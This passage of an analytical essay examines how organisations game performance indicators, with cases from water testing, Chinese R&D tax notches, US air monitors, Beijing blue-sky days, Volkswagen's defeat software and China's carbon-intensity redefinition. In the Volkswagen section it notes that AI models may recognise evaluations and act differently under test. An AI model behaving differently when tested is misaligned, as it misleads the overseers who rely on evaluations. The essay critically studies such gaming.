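In March 2026, the Office for Statistics Regulation concluded in its *Review of compliance with the Code of Practice for Statistics* (2026) that the waiting-time figures still met official standards, but asked NHS England to explain unreported removals and reduce them. NHS England began including these removals in its monthly figures in April. In a letter to Andrew that July, the regulator said the figures still didn't clearly separate treated patients from those removed without treatment, or show who had later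 rejoined the list. The 65.3% may therefore be accurate for the people on the list without showing how many others left it because they were treated and how many were removed without treatment.

### Adding samples of clean water

The US Environmental Protection Agency's Total Coliform Rule, in the form it took from 1990, gave water suppliers a reason to enlarge the denominator, the number of samples tested. Suppliers had to test their water each month for coliform bacteria, which are mostly harmless but can indicate that sewage or soil has got into the pipes. A supplier that collected at least 40 samples in a month broke the rule if more than 5% tested positive.

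A water supplier with three positives in 40 samples has a rate of 7.5%, which is a violation. If it takes another 20 samples and all are clean, it has three positives in 60, or exactly 5%, and complies even though the water is no cleaner. Adding easy cases is expensive when each one is a patient, but water samples are cheap, and the supplier can decide to take more after seeing the early results.

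Smaller suppliers could gain even more from extra samples. A supplier that collected fewer than 40 samples broke the rule with its second positive. If it had two positives in 30 samples, it could take ten more, and if all ten were clean it would have two in 40, again exactly 5%. The extra samples would move it from a rule that allowed one positive to a rule that allowed two.

*Sampling Out* (Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead, 2009) looked for this behaviour in monthly records from more than 500 Massachusetts water systems between 1993 and 2003. Extra samples can have legitimate explanations, since a careful manager may want more information about a possible leak and the rule itself required repeat samples after a positive result. The study therefore examined which systems oversampled voluntarily, and found that those most likely to avoid a violation by taking extra samples were also the most likely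 to take them. It estimated that a significant number of additional violations would have occurred if systems had taken only the required number of samples.

The number of violations that extra sampling prevented depends on which samples would not have been taken otherwise. If a supplier had to take 40 samples, took 60 and found three positives, all three might have been in the first 40, in which case taking the extra 20 hid a violation. But if all three were among the extra 20, the supplier found the bacteria only because it took more samples than required. The pattern across systems is good evidence that the threshold influenced sampling, but weaker evidence about any particular supplier.

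In 2016 the agency changed the consequences of going over 5%. A supplier that does so must now look for defects and fix them, but going over is no longer a violation in itself. Suppliers still have some reason to dilute their results, but less than before.

### Relabelling expenses as research

When an indicator counts money, a body can raise it by relabelling existing spending, without adding or removing anything. Any promise to devote a share of resources to a purpose has this weakness, including AI companies' pledges of computing power for safety research.

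One of the best-measured cases is China's InnoCom programme, under which firms that qualified as high-tech paid corporate income tax at 15% instead of 25%. Among other conditions, a firm must spend a set share of its sales on research and development. From 2008 the share was 6% for firms with sales below 50 million yuan, 4% for those with sales up to 200 million and 3% for larger ones. Each required share creates a notch, a point at which a small change in the measured value brings a large jump in reward.

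A firm with sales of 100 million yuan, a taxable profit of 15 million and research spending of 3 million would need 4 million of research spending to qualify.

- If it does nothing, it pays 25% tax and keeps 11.25 million yuan.
- If it spends another million on research, its profit falls to 14 million, it pays 15% and it keeps 11.9 million.
- If it reclassifies a million of existing office costs as research, its profit stays at 15 million and it keeps 12.75 million.

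Real research pays, but relabelling pays more if the tax authority doesn't notice.

In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and colleagues (2021) studied the programme using administrative tax records. Firms clustered just above the required shares, and the researchers used this bunching to estimate how much the tax cut had raised reported research spending. But bunching in reported spending doesn't show whether firms did more research or relabelled other expenses as research.

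To separate them, the researchers used the fact that Chinese accounting includes research in administrative expenses. A firm that relabels other administrative costs as research must report less of those costs, while a firm that really expands its research has no particular reason to cut them at the same moment. They found that other administrative expenses dropped abruptly, relative to sales, just where reported research crossed the threshold.

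They then fitted a model of how firms choose between real and relabelled research, and estimated that relabelling made up 24.2% of reported research spending. An earlier working paper estimated that it made up as much as 30% of the *increase* in research, rather than of the total. Both estimates depend on assumptions, and neither would include relabelled spending from outside administrative expenses. Most of the reported research still appears to have been real, and the researchers estimated that doubling genuine research raised a firm's productivity by 9%.

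They also found that a threshold can work better than an ordinary tax credit when relabelling is common. A credit pays a firm for every yuan it relabels, while a threshold pays nothing to firms that fall short of it. A threshold may therefore cost the government less than a credit open to every firm, even though the jump in reward gives firms near the threshold a reason to relabel.

### What counts as medical care

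American health insurers face a similar test under the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform. Since 2011 they have had to spend at least 80% of premiums on care in the markets for individuals and small employers, and at least 85% in the market for large employers. An insurer that falls short must refund the difference to its customers. The percentage is called the medical loss ratio:

(medical claims + spending to improve the quality of care) ÷ (premiums − taxes and fees)

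Suppose an insurer in the 80% market collects $100 million in premiums after taxes and fees. It pays $77 million in claims and spends $2 million on improving quality. Its ratio is 79%, so it owes customers $1 million. If it relabels $1 million of administrative costs as quality improvement, it owes nothing. Each relabelled dollar saves a dollar in refunds until the insurer reaches 80%, so there is no notch.

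Most claims are easy to identify, so much of the argument has been about what counts as quality improvement. Helping diabetic patients manage their condition clearly counts, but a computer system that serves both patients and the billing department is harder to classify. In a 2022 rule, the US Department of Health and Human Services reported that some insurers had counted part of their spending on office space, travel and marketing as quality improvement. The rule limited the category to costs directly related to improving quality. A few years earlier, the department had loosened the requirements by letting insurers claim a flat 0.8% of premiums for quality improvement without itemising it, an option the government later withdrew.

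Insurance brokers lobbied to have their commissions left out of the denominator, but the government refused. If $5 million of the $100 million in the example had gone on commissions, excluding it would have raised the ratio from 79% to 83% without any change in what the insurer spent on patients.

An insurer can also reach 80% by paying more for care. *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2019) compared insurers below the required ratio when the rule was introduced with those already above it. Claims rose almost one-for-one with an insurer's distance below the threshold, by 7% in the individual market and 2% in the group market, and premiums didn't fall. These were real payments to doctors and hospitals, so an auditor looking for relabelled expenses would have found nothing wrong. But the rule was supposed to make insurance cheaper, and an insurer that must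 spend 80% of its premiums on care has less reason to bargain over prices. If it also owns clinics, it can pay them generously, count the payments as care and keep the profit within its corporate group.

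## Choosing when, where and how to measure

A body can also raise its figure without changing the definition or the count, if it can influence when, where or how compliance is measured. Overseers can rarely measure everything, so they take samples and assume that the samples resemble the rest. That assumption fails when the people being measured know, or can choose, which times or places are sampled. The published figure may then be accurate for the sample but a poor guide to everything else.

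### Air monitors that run one day in six

Under the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the average concentration of particulate matter, tiny particles of soot and dust that damage the lungs and heart. A county that exceeds the limits faces costly controls on its industry. Many monitors collect the particles on a filter, which a technician must fetch and send to a laboratory. In 1993 the EPA estimated that a site cost about $41,000 a year to run every day and $21,000 to run every sixth day. It therefore let many sites run every sixth day, and published the dates a year ahead.

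*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) studied air pollution near monitors that run only every sixth day. To cover the days when the monitors were off, it used a NASA satellite that estimates the particles in the air from how much sunlight they block. In the areas around 1,193 sites between 2001 and 2013, particle levels were on average 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. They were roughly flat across the five unmonitored days and fell only on the sixth. The day of the week and the weather are unlikely to explain this, because a six-day cycle moves through all the days of the week and the weather doesn't follow one.

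The gap appeared only where someone had a reason to create it. Zou found none around sites that ran every day, or around some 800 monitors that mostly followed the same calendar but measured toxic pollutants with no legal standard. When agencies retired 490 of the one-day-in-six sites, the gap around them closed because pollution rose on what would have been the monitored days and hardly changed on the others. This suggests that people had been cutting pollution on monitored days, not simply moving it to the days in between.

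The gap between monitored and unmonitored days averaged only 1.6%, but it exceeded 7% when a county's fine-particle level in the previous month had been above the annual limit, then 15 micrograms per cubic metre. Suppose a county averages 14.2 micrograms on monitored days, and its level is 7% higher on the five days in every six that are not monitored. Its true average is just over 15, above the limit, but its official record shows compliance.

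Zou doubted that factories had coordinated this on their own, because they don't usually see the previous month's readings. Local governments do, and they suffer when the EPA penalises their county. They also issue "Action Day" warnings, which ask residents to drive less and save energy when they expect bad air. Zou found that a warning was about 10% more likely on a monitored day. The increase amounts to only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so warnings can't be the whole explanation. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product factories, which run at about 60% of capacity and can shift production between days more easily than power stations can. These patterns suggest likely methods but don't show who used them.

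The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) also found worse air on off-days, but at different kinds of sites than Zou did. Using modelled pollution levels for 2014 to 2020, the inspectors found that the air was about 9% worse on off-days near sites that ran one day in three, and 4% worse near sites meant to run daily. Their result for one-day-in-six sites was inconclusive, whereas Zou had found a gap at those sites and no significant gap at the other two kinds.

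Zou's study is the stronger of the two. He checked that his result held after controlling for weather and season, while the inspectors simply compared on-days with off-days and included days of wildfire smoke. Their pollution estimates also drew partly on readings from ground monitors, so the estimates may have been less accurate when a monitor was off. The inspectors acknowledged most of these limits and said they had found no evidence of malicious behaviour at any particular site. The EPA replied that its own analyses, which it did not share, did not support the findings. It had already agreed to stop publishing the calendar, in December 2024.

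Some sites are meant to run every day and are off only when something interrupts them, so the calendar can't explain a gap there. But an agency that expects a smoggy day could schedule maintenance for that day. The EPA generally accepts a site's results if the agency reports readings for 75% of the scheduled days, so an agency could miss readings on many of its worst days and still comply. In 2022 EPA staff checked whether a higher proportion of readings was missing on high-pollution days. They didn't find this pattern across the network as a whole, but they did find it at 79 of 1,343 fine-particle sites.

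### Beijing's monitoring stations

In China, the local officials responsible for air quality also had a say in where the monitoring stations stood. The government published a daily air pollution index for major cities and counted a day as a "blue sky day" if the index was 100 or less. *‘Effortless Perfection’* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) describes how this count affected officials between 2006 and 2010. A national assessment gave a city no points for air quality if fewer than 30% of its days were blue-sky days, and the full 20 points if more than 85% were (about 310 days a year). Between those thresholds, each extra blue-sky day added about a tenth of a point. Good results could help an official win promotion.

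Beijing calculated its index from an average across selected stations. In *Seeing Through the Smog*, the environmental consultant Steven Andrews found that the city used the same stations from 1998 to 2005. In 2006 it dropped two stations in heavy traffic areas from the calculation and added three away from traffic. Andrews calculated that 38 of the 241 blue-sky days reported for 2006 would have failed at the original stations, and that the 2007 count would have been 55 days lower. According to Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, he concluded that Beijing would have missed its blue-sky goals in both years without the switch.

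Andrews could compare the two sets of stations because Beijing kept publishing readings from the dropped ones until 2008. That year it added three more stations in the cleaner outer suburbs.

Boyd and Meng report in *Battle of the blue skies* that a senior Beijing environmental official denied that the city had stopped using its two most polluted stations. His bureau had admitted in 2008 to moving stations, but said it had not meant to deceive anyone. Wei Fusheng, a former chief engineer at China's national monitoring centre, said that stations should normally stand 50 to 100 metres from a road so that traffic doesn't dominate their readings, and that Beijing needed suburban stations because the city was spreading outwards. Those may be good reasons for a new network, but they don't make its results comparable with the old network's. Wei said that there was normally a process to keep the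 data comparable, but that it might not always work.

The station changes explain only part of the improvement. Beijing reported 100 blue-sky days in 1998 and 286 in 2010. In an article for Dialogue Earth, Andrews estimated that the 2010 figure would have been about 71 days lower without the station changes, which is less than 40% of the increase. Looser national standards from 2000 also raised the count, and some of the reported readings were probably false.

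### Too few days just over the line

If officials report honestly, a city should have about as many days with an index slightly above 100 as slightly below it. Andrews found that several cities had roughly equal numbers of both when daily reporting began, but no longer did a few years later.

| City and year | Days at 96–100 (pass) | Days at 101–105 (fail) |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 2001 | 12 | 12 |
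| Beijing, 2007 | 57 | 5 |
| Xi'an, 2000 | 21 | 20 |
| Xi'an, 2007 | 48 | 0 |
| Chongqing, 2001 | 24 | 28 |
| Chongqing, 2003 | 56 | 1 |

In Beijing, the imbalance disappeared when Andrews recalculated the index using the original stations, so it seems to have come from how the city produced its official number.

A city could also gain blue-sky days by closing factories or banning cars when pollution was about to exceed the limit. Ghanem and Zhang don't count this as manipulation, because it temporarily reduces pollution. They argue that such measures might cause a build-up of days below the limit but not a sudden break at it, since officials can't control a day's pollution precisely. The spike in English ambulance times at eight minutes was suspicious for the same reason.

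Their test checks whether the number of days changes abruptly between just below the line and just above it. They used confidential government data on pollution concentrations in 113 cities from 2001 to 2010, rather than the index, because the formula that converts concentrations into the index can itself create breaks. About half the cities had a suspicious break in their readings for PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across), but there was no such break for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide. That fits the incentive, because PM10 was the main reason most cities missed blue-sky days.

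Ghanem and Zhang also compared pairs of similar cities under similar weather. Suspicious reporting was more likely on days with good visibility and little wind. Without wind, pollution doesn't blow away, but if the air looks clear, few people will question a low reading. They describe all this evidence as consistent with manipulation, not as proof of it. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) estimates that manipulation affected between 4% and 16.8% of Beijing's reported blue-sky days each year.

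### What changed when reporting became automatic

A test for a break in the data at the threshold can't detect officials who lower every reading by a similar amount. China's move to automatic reporting made it possible to look for this kind of manipulation. In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing began publishing hourly readings of fine particles, which were more detailed and typically higher than the official figures, and the public began to doubt the government's data. The government then built a network that sent readings from each station to the central authorities in real time.

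In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020) compared reported pollution just before and just after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 immediately rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average level after the switch, and stayed higher. Satellite measurements showed no jump at the same time, so the air had probably not become dirtier.

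The instruments and methods for measuring PM10 hadn't changed. Local bureaus had previously collected and passed on the readings without outside checks, so they could leave out the most polluted hours or enter a lower number. Under the new system, the central authorities could see each reading as it came in and received an alert when neighbouring stations disagreed. They also required readings from at least 324 days to calculate an annual average, up from 60.

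The reform made both falsification and selective omission harder, so the jump doesn't show how much of the under-reporting came from each. But it suggests that under-reporting went well beyond a few days that narrowly missed the blue-sky threshold. The economists estimated the jump separately for 74 cities and found significant under-reporting in 33. It tended to be worse in poorer and more polluted cities.

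Some cities switched to automatic reporting before their deadline, and might have picked a season of cleaner air to hide the jump in reported pollution. Greenstone and colleagues therefore also analysed the cities that switched on the deadline. Officials can still tamper with the air around an automatic monitor. Chinese media have reported people spraying water in front of one, though Greenstone and colleagues thought this might be less common than misreporting.

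### Volkswagen's test-recognising software

Regulators approve a new car model after testing its exhaust in a laboratory. The car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed sequence of speeds. In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of equipping nearly half a million diesel cars sold in the United States with software that could detect when this test was under way.

The software monitored the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. A car on rollers can run for 20 minutes at changing speeds without anyone turning the wheel, which hardly ever happens on a road. When these readings matched the test, the software ran the pollution controls fully. At other times it made them less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog.

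Researchers at West Virginia University, commissioned by a research group called the International Council on Clean Transportation, had discovered the discrepancy by fitting portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Two were Volkswagens that had passed in the laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times.

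These results showed that something was wrong but not why. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. It admitted using the software only after American regulators threatened not to approve its next year's diesel models.

Tuning a product to a test is different from designing it to recognise the test. An engineer who tunes a car might choose gears that suit the speeds in the test sequence. The car will pollute less in the laboratory than in typical driving, but it will do equally well on a road at the same speeds in similar conditions, so the test result is accurate for those conditions but misleading about others. A car that recognises the test can behave differently on the road even at the same speeds and temperatures, so its result doesn't reliably predict its emissions outside the laboratory.

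The two problems also need different solutions. Regulators can make tuning less rewarding by testing cars at more speeds and temperatures. That won't stop recognition if the car's software can still detect each new test, for instance because the steering wheel never moves. Regulators then need to make the test indistinguishable from normal driving or examine the software itself. The same difficulty arises with AI models that recognise evaluations.

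### Hidden letters at Royal Mail

People can also change their behaviour when they know an inspector is coming. In March 2026, ten postal workers told the BBC that managers at Royal Mail, Britain's main letter carrier, often instructed them to "take the mail for a ride" when a senior manager visited. The Independent's *Royal Mail postal workers claim they are told to hide mail* (2026) quotes one worker as saying that line managers put leftover letters in a trolley, moved them out of sight and brought them back the next day. Another said this let an office class a delivery round as complete.

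Royal Mail disputes these allegations. It said the claims "do not reflect how our delivery operations work" and that it would take any suggestion of hidden mail very seriously. It pointed to its tracking technology, independent measurement and around 100 unannounced spot checks a week. Unannounced checks would make it harder to clear letters away beforehand.

Even if the allegations are true, hiding letters would not raise the official delivery figure. Ofcom (2026), the postal regulator, explains that this figure comes from independently audited tests that time hundreds of thousands of items sent through the post each year. A test letter in the hidden trolley would arrive late and lower the figure, whatever a manager saw in the delivery office. Hiding letters could still mislead senior managers about which offices were falling behind, and so delay fixing them.

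Royal Mail also said that it delivered 92% of letters on time. That is higher than both official figures The Independent quotes for autumn 2025, 77.5% for first-class mail and 91.6% for second-class, so it can't be an average of the two. The company must have used a different period, mix of mail or measure.

If staff could identify the test letters, they could deliver those first and raise the official figure without improving the service. The workers quoted by The Independent didn't allege this, and the results give no sign of it. In the year to March 2026, Royal Mail delivered 75.7% of first-class mail by the next working day, far below the target of 93%, which Ofcom has since cut to 90%.

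## Changing the definition or the target

An overseer can lower the target, as Ofcom did when it cut Royal Mail's next-day target from 93% to 90% without changing the method for counting late letters. It can also keep the target and change what the indicator counts, which is harder for outsiders to notice. China's government did this in 2026 with its main climate measure, after falling behind a target it had set for itself.

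### Royal Mail's lower targets

Ofcom set the new targets in July 2025, after a public consultation, and they took effect in April 2026. It also cut the second-class target, for delivery within three working days, from 98.5% to 95%. Royal Mail may now deliver 100 of every 1,000 first-class items late, up from 70, and 50 of every 1,000 second-class items late, up from 15.

Ofcom's main reason was that people send far fewer letters. Royal Mail delivered 20 billion a year two decades ago and 6.5 billion in 2025, and it has lost hundreds of millions of pounds in recent years. Ofcom also added a backstop that requires 99% of mail to arrive no more than two days late (Ofcom, 2025). This gives Royal Mail a reason to hurry letters that have already missed the main target.

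Ofcom judged earlier results against the old, higher targets. In October 2025, three months after announcing the lower targets, it fined Royal Mail £21 million because only 77% of first-class and 92.5% of second-class mail had arrived on time in 2024–25. In June 2026 it opened an investigation into the following year, when the second-class figure fell to 90.2%, and again used the old targets. Royal Mail would have missed the new targets in both years too. Ofcom has fined it more than £37 million in total since 2023.

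Ofcom can still excuse Royal Mail for missing a target if events beyond the company's control caused the miss. It found no breach in the three years to March 2022 because of the pandemic. This discretion has so far mattered more for Royal Mail than the lower targets have.

### China's 18% target

Carbon intensity is the amount of carbon dioxide a country emits per unit of economic output (GDP). It can fall while emissions rise, as long as the economy grows faster. China's five-year plan for 2021–25 set a target of cutting it by 18%. Analysts at the time expected a cut of 20% or more, according to *What does China’s 15th ‘five-year plan’ mean for climate change?* (Patel, 2026). But much of China's growth during and after the pandemic came from industries that use a lot of energy. In September 2025 the environment minister, Huang Runqiu, admitted that the country's carbon-intensity targets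 had become "more challenging".

Myllyvirta (2026) calculated in *China's new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions* that the government's published annual figures added up to a fall in carbon intensity of only 12.4%. Eco-Business' *China's new carbon target tests balance between GDP growth and climate action* gives 13%. Three specialists at a research institute defend the government's new method in Dialogue Earth's *China's new carbon-intensity measure has not changed its climate pledges*, but still put the fall under the old method at 13–15%. China clearly missed its target on any of these estimates. Yet in March 2026 the government reported in its next five-year plan that carbon intensity had fallen by 17.7%.

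Outside estimates also showed that 16 of 30 provinces were unlikely to meet their own 2025 targets if trends from 2021 to 2023 continued. These estimates, from Li, Miller and colleagues (2026) in *China’s Policy Transition from Energy to Emissions Control*, counted only carbon dioxide from energy.

Most of the improvement came from revising the figures for earlier years. Carbon intensity officially fell 5% in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's CO2 emissions per 10,000 yuan of GDP down 5% in 2025* (2026). The five-year fall of 17.7% therefore implies a fall of about 13% over the first four years (1 − 0.823/0.95). With the same 5% for 2025, the old five-year total of 12.4% implies only about 8% over those four years.

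The change also halves the growth in emissions that outsiders calculate from the official figures:

emissions growth = (1 + GDP growth) × (1 − fall in carbon intensity) − 1

China's GDP grew by about 30% over the five years, so a 12.4% fall in carbon intensity means emissions rose by 14% (1.30 × 0.876 = 1.14), while a 17.7% fall means they rose by only 7% (1.30 × 0.823 = 1.07). The difference is roughly 700 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about as much as Germany emits.

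### What the government added and removed

Under the old method, the government counted carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, including the coal, oil and gas that factories use as raw material for chemicals. Myllyvirta could closely reproduce the official figures using this method, and China gave the same definition in a 2024 report to the United Nations. In February 2026, a footnote in the government's annual statistical report instead referred to emissions from "energy activities and industrial production".

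The new scope therefore includes industrial process emissions, which come from chemical reactions rather than burning fuel. Cement works are one of the largest sources, because limestone gives off carbon dioxide when they heat it. Teng Fei, an energy researcher at Tsinghua University, also explains in the article Eco-Business republished that the figure now includes process emissions.

Myllyvirta believes that the government also stopped counting fuels used as raw material. This is less certain. Researchers inferred the change from modelling, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. China's state planner and environment ministry did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions.

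Counting more emissions can improve the result. The indicator measures change, so adding a source whose emissions are shrinking makes the total grow more slowly. Suppose fuel emissions rise from 100 tonnes to 114 while the economy grows by 30%, so that carbon intensity falls by 12%. If the indicator also counts cement emissions, which fall from 10 tonnes to 7 over the same period, the total rises from 110 tonnes to 121, an increase of only 10%. Carbon intensity then falls by 15%, even though actual emissions are the same in both cases.

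China's cement output fell by 30% between 2020 and 2025 as its property market slumped. The use of fossil fuels as raw material grew by 13% a year, and its share of all fossil fuel consumption rose from 7% to 13%. If Myllyvirta is right about the scope, the government raised the reported progress both by adding cement, which was shrinking, and by removing raw-material use, which was growing fast.

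### Emissions that the new scope doesn't explain

Myllyvirta tried to reproduce the new figure by adding and removing these sources.

| Change in yearly emissions between 2020 and 2025 | Million tonnes |
|---|---|
| Fossil fuels, on the old scope | +1,430 |
| Cement production | −300 |
| Extra carbon stored in plastics, asphalt and rubber | −100 |
| Burning waste plastic, and making metals | +60 |
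| Total on the new scope, as Myllyvirta reconstructs it | about +1,070 |
| Total implied by the government's new figure | +690 |
| Unexplained | about 380 |

The items are rounded estimates, so they don't add up exactly. By the same arithmetic as before, an increase of 1,070 million tonnes would mean that carbon intensity fell by roughly 15%. On this reconstruction, the change of scope explains only about half of the improvement, and with that change alone China would still have missed its target by about three percentage points.

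The unexplained part probably has to do with the chemical industry. When a factory turns coal into plastic, some of the carbon stays in the product and the rest escapes as carbon dioxide. A government that stops counting the coal as fuel should still count the escaped carbon dioxide as a process emission. Only about 30% of the carbon ends up in the product when factories make olefins, a basic ingredient of plastics, from coal. Ammonia, the basis of most fertiliser, contains no carbon, and China's output of it rose by 52% in five years.

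For the official figure to be right, the extra carbon stored in products would have to equal about 500 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Production figures account for only about 110 million. Myllyvirta concludes that the government either left out some emissions on purpose or failed to measure them, and thinks older data suggest it failed to measure them. China reported a 13% rise in process emissions from chemicals between 2018 and 2021, a period when the industry's use of fossil fuels as raw material rose by 29%.

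The three specialists object that such reconstructions are unreliable because analysts have to estimate China's process emissions, which it doesn't regularly publish, and because China occasionally revises its GDP figures. These are fair reasons to treat the 380 million tonnes as a rough estimate. But revised GDP alone could explain the jump from 12.4% to 17.7% only if the economy had ended the period about 6% larger than the growth figures suggested. The government could settle the matter by publishing its calculation.

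### The effect on the 2030 pledge

In 2021 China pledged under the Paris climate agreement to cut its carbon intensity by more than 65% from its 2005 level by 2030. Under the old scope, meeting this pledge would have required a further cut of 23% between 2025 and 2030. If the new figure for 2021–25 replaces the old one, the remaining cut shrinks to about 18% (1 − 0.77 × 0.876/0.823). The new five-year plan sets a target of 17%. Xinhua's *China targets 17-pct cut in carbon intensity by 2030* (2026) reports that the government repeated this target in a national climate plan that July.

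If the economy grows by 5% a year, it will be about 28% larger in 2030. A 23% cut in carbon intensity would then require emissions to fall by about 2%, but a 17% cut would let them rise by about 6%. Myllyvirta gave Patel a range of 3–6% for this increase, presumably to allow for slower growth.

The three specialists deny that the pledge has become easier. They argue that under the Paris system it will be judged on China's national emissions inventory, a detailed account that the environment ministry prepares for the United Nations, and that a domestic indicator can't alter that. Their argument is weaker because countries may define their own pledges under the agreement, and China's original pledge didn't define carbon intensity. Whether the pledge has become easier depends largely on the definition China uses in its next report to the United Nations, due by the end of 2026, and on whether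 it recalculates the 2005 figure to match. Over 25 years, a wider scope could help China much less than it did during the cement slump.

An easier target doesn't require anyone to emit more. Myllyvirta (2026), in *China’s CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use*, estimated that emissions fell by 1% in the second quarter of 2026, during the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz. But if emissions start rising again, the official indicator may not show it.

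### The case for the new scope

The three specialists make a good case for counting process emissions. A cement works can't eliminate them by switching to clean electricity, and until now the five-year targets gave local governments no reason to reduce them. Counting them also brings the targets closer to international practice and helps prepare for the limit on total emissions that China plans to add to its intensity targets.

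They also defend adding cement while it was in decline, because the lower 2025 level becomes the starting point for the next target. If construction recovers, the extra emissions will count against that target. Teng similarly says the new 17% target may be harder to meet than the old 18% one because nobody knows whether the property slump will continue. Larsen, writing for the Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics, defends the weaker targets as insurance that lets China burn more coal if its oil and gas imports are disrupted.

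These are arguments for using the new scope from 2026, but they don't justify applying it to a period that had already ended, against a target that the government had set on the old scope. The three specialists concede that the timing made the result look closer to the target, and that China should publish more data. Myllyvirta called the revision "opportunistic" in comments to Patel. That is a judgement about motive, which the figures can't prove. The revised result was still 0.3 percentage points short of the target, and a government determined to claim success could presumably have closed that gap too.

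The definition may still be unsettled for industry. *碳排放双控，工业和信息化领域怎样推进* (周, 2026) reports on a separate plan to cut the carbon intensity of larger industrial firms by at least 17% by 2030. In the article, Wei Yiming, who heads a carbon-neutrality laboratory at the Beijing Institute of Technology, says officials and researchers still need to clarify which emissions that measure covers.

### The earlier change to energy intensity

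China had already changed a related indicator, energy intensity, the energy used per unit of GDP. In 2023 energy use grew faster than the economy, so energy intensity should have risen, but the statistics bureau reported a 0.5% fall. Dialogue Earth's *How China completely redefined a key energy target* explains that the bureau had stopped counting renewable and nuclear energy.

The change made sense because, under the old definition, a province that built a solar farm to power a new factory used more energy and moved away from its target. The new definition didn't count the solar power, which gave local governments a strong incentive to build more of it. The state planner also announced the change openly, as the first achievement in the energy section of its annual plan.

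China kept its 2021–25 target at a 13.5% cut in energy use per unit of GDP even after it stopped counting non-fossil energy. Dialogue Earth points out that this made the target easier to meet. The government was also planning to raise the non-fossil share of energy from 15.9% to 20%, which would reduce the fossil share from 84.1% to 80%. That alone would cut fossil energy per unit of GDP by about 5%, even if nobody used energy more efficiently. To be as demanding as before, the target would have had to rise to nearly 18% (1 − 0.865 × 0.951).

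The new definition still makes a large difference. According to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China*, energy intensity fell by 5.1% in 2025, after deducting non-fossil energy and energy used as raw material. Total energy use rose by 3.5% that year and GDP by 5%, so without the deductions the fall was about 1.4%. Readers can calculate this because the bureau states what it deducted and still publishes total energy use, but they can't do the same for carbon intensity.

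### Planning decisions with agreed extensions

Under English planning targets, deadlines can be extended case by case. A council normally has eight weeks to decide a small application and 13 weeks to decide a major one. If the applicant agrees to an extension, a decision by the later date counts as on time.

Suppose a council decides 100 major applications: 30 within 13 weeks, 55 after that but within an agreed extension, and 15 later still. Its score is 85%, although it decided only 30% by the original deadline.

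Extensions can help both sides. A developer may need another month to redesign an entrance, and would rather wait than receive a refusal and start again. But an applicant may also agree only because the council is behind and would otherwise probably refuse the application. The 85% includes decisions delayed for either reason. Publishing the 30% beside it would show how much the council relies on extensions, but not how many were for its own convenience.

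### Telling honest revision from gaming

All of these changes made compliance easier, so the direction of a change can't settle whether it was honest. A change that makes compliance easier still deserves a closer look, especially if it turns a clear miss into a near miss or a pass.

| Change | Announced before the result was known? | Can readers still see the result on the old terms? | Who decided? | Did the target change to match the new definition? |
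|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Mail's targets | Yes | Yes | The regulator | The definition stayed the same |
| China's energy intensity | Partway through the period | Roughly, by calculation | The government that had to meet the target | No |
| China's carbon intensity, 2021–25 | No | Only from outside estimates | The government that had to meet the target | No |
| Planning extensions | The rule, yes; each extension, often only when a decision is running late | Only if the council's score without extensions is available | The council and the applicant | No |

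The timing of a change in definition matters because someone who already knows the result can choose the definition that improves it. Announcing the change beforehand prevents this only if the announcement specifies the new definition. The Chinese government's 2024 work plan, *完善碳排放统计核算体系工作方案*, promised a new national system of carbon statistics by 2025, but Myllyvirta found no official announcement that the government would change the definition of carbon intensity and apply the new one to the years since 2020.

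Publishing figures on both the old and new basis is the most useful safeguard, because readers don't have to guess at motives. Steven Andrews could measure the effect of Beijing's new air-monitoring stations only because the city kept publishing readings from the old ones. If China had reported a 17.7% fall on the new scope and about 12% on the old, the change would have misled few people. Ryna Cui, a public policy researcher at the University of Maryland, told Carbon Brief, the website that published Myllyvirta's analysis, that the coverage of China's climate goals was improving, but that inconsistency between how targets were set and tracked left "room for manipulation".

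It also matters who decides on the change. Ofcom has its own interests, including a legal duty to keep the postal service financially sustainable, but it gains nothing directly when Royal Mail meets its targets. China's government set its target, changed the measure and announced the result, much as an AI company can with its own safety policy. A government or company in this position can still revise its terms honestly, but it needs to publish more evidence than an independent regulator would, because nobody else has approved the change.

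Adjusting the target to match a new definition can be difficult because it may require a forecast. For energy intensity, the government could have estimated the adjustment in advance from its own clean energy plan, but for carbon intensity it would have had to predict the cement slump, and a forecast made in 2021 could have been badly wrong. It is safer to judge a period already under way by its original terms and apply the new definition from the next period. Ofcom did this when it investigated Royal Mail's 2025–26 results against the old 93% target, even though it had already chosen the lower one.

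## Design features that invite gaming, and remedies that have been tested

People can game an indicator even when its definition and target stay fixed. Much of the incentive comes from how the overseer ties rewards to the figure, and economists have modelled several ways this happens. Their models assume only that people notice what gets rewarded, not that they lie.

### Rewarding one task out of two

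In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the worker can move time freely between the tasks, rewarding the measured ones draws effort away from the rest.

Suppose a hospital pharmacist divides her week between filling prescriptions promptly, which the hospital can measure, and checking them for dangerous drug combinations, which it can't. She will work 32 hours for a flat salary and doesn't mind how she divides them. The benefit to patients from each task is the square root of the hours she spends on it, so each extra hour adds less than the one before.

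| | Hours filling prescriptions | Hours checking | Benefit to patients |
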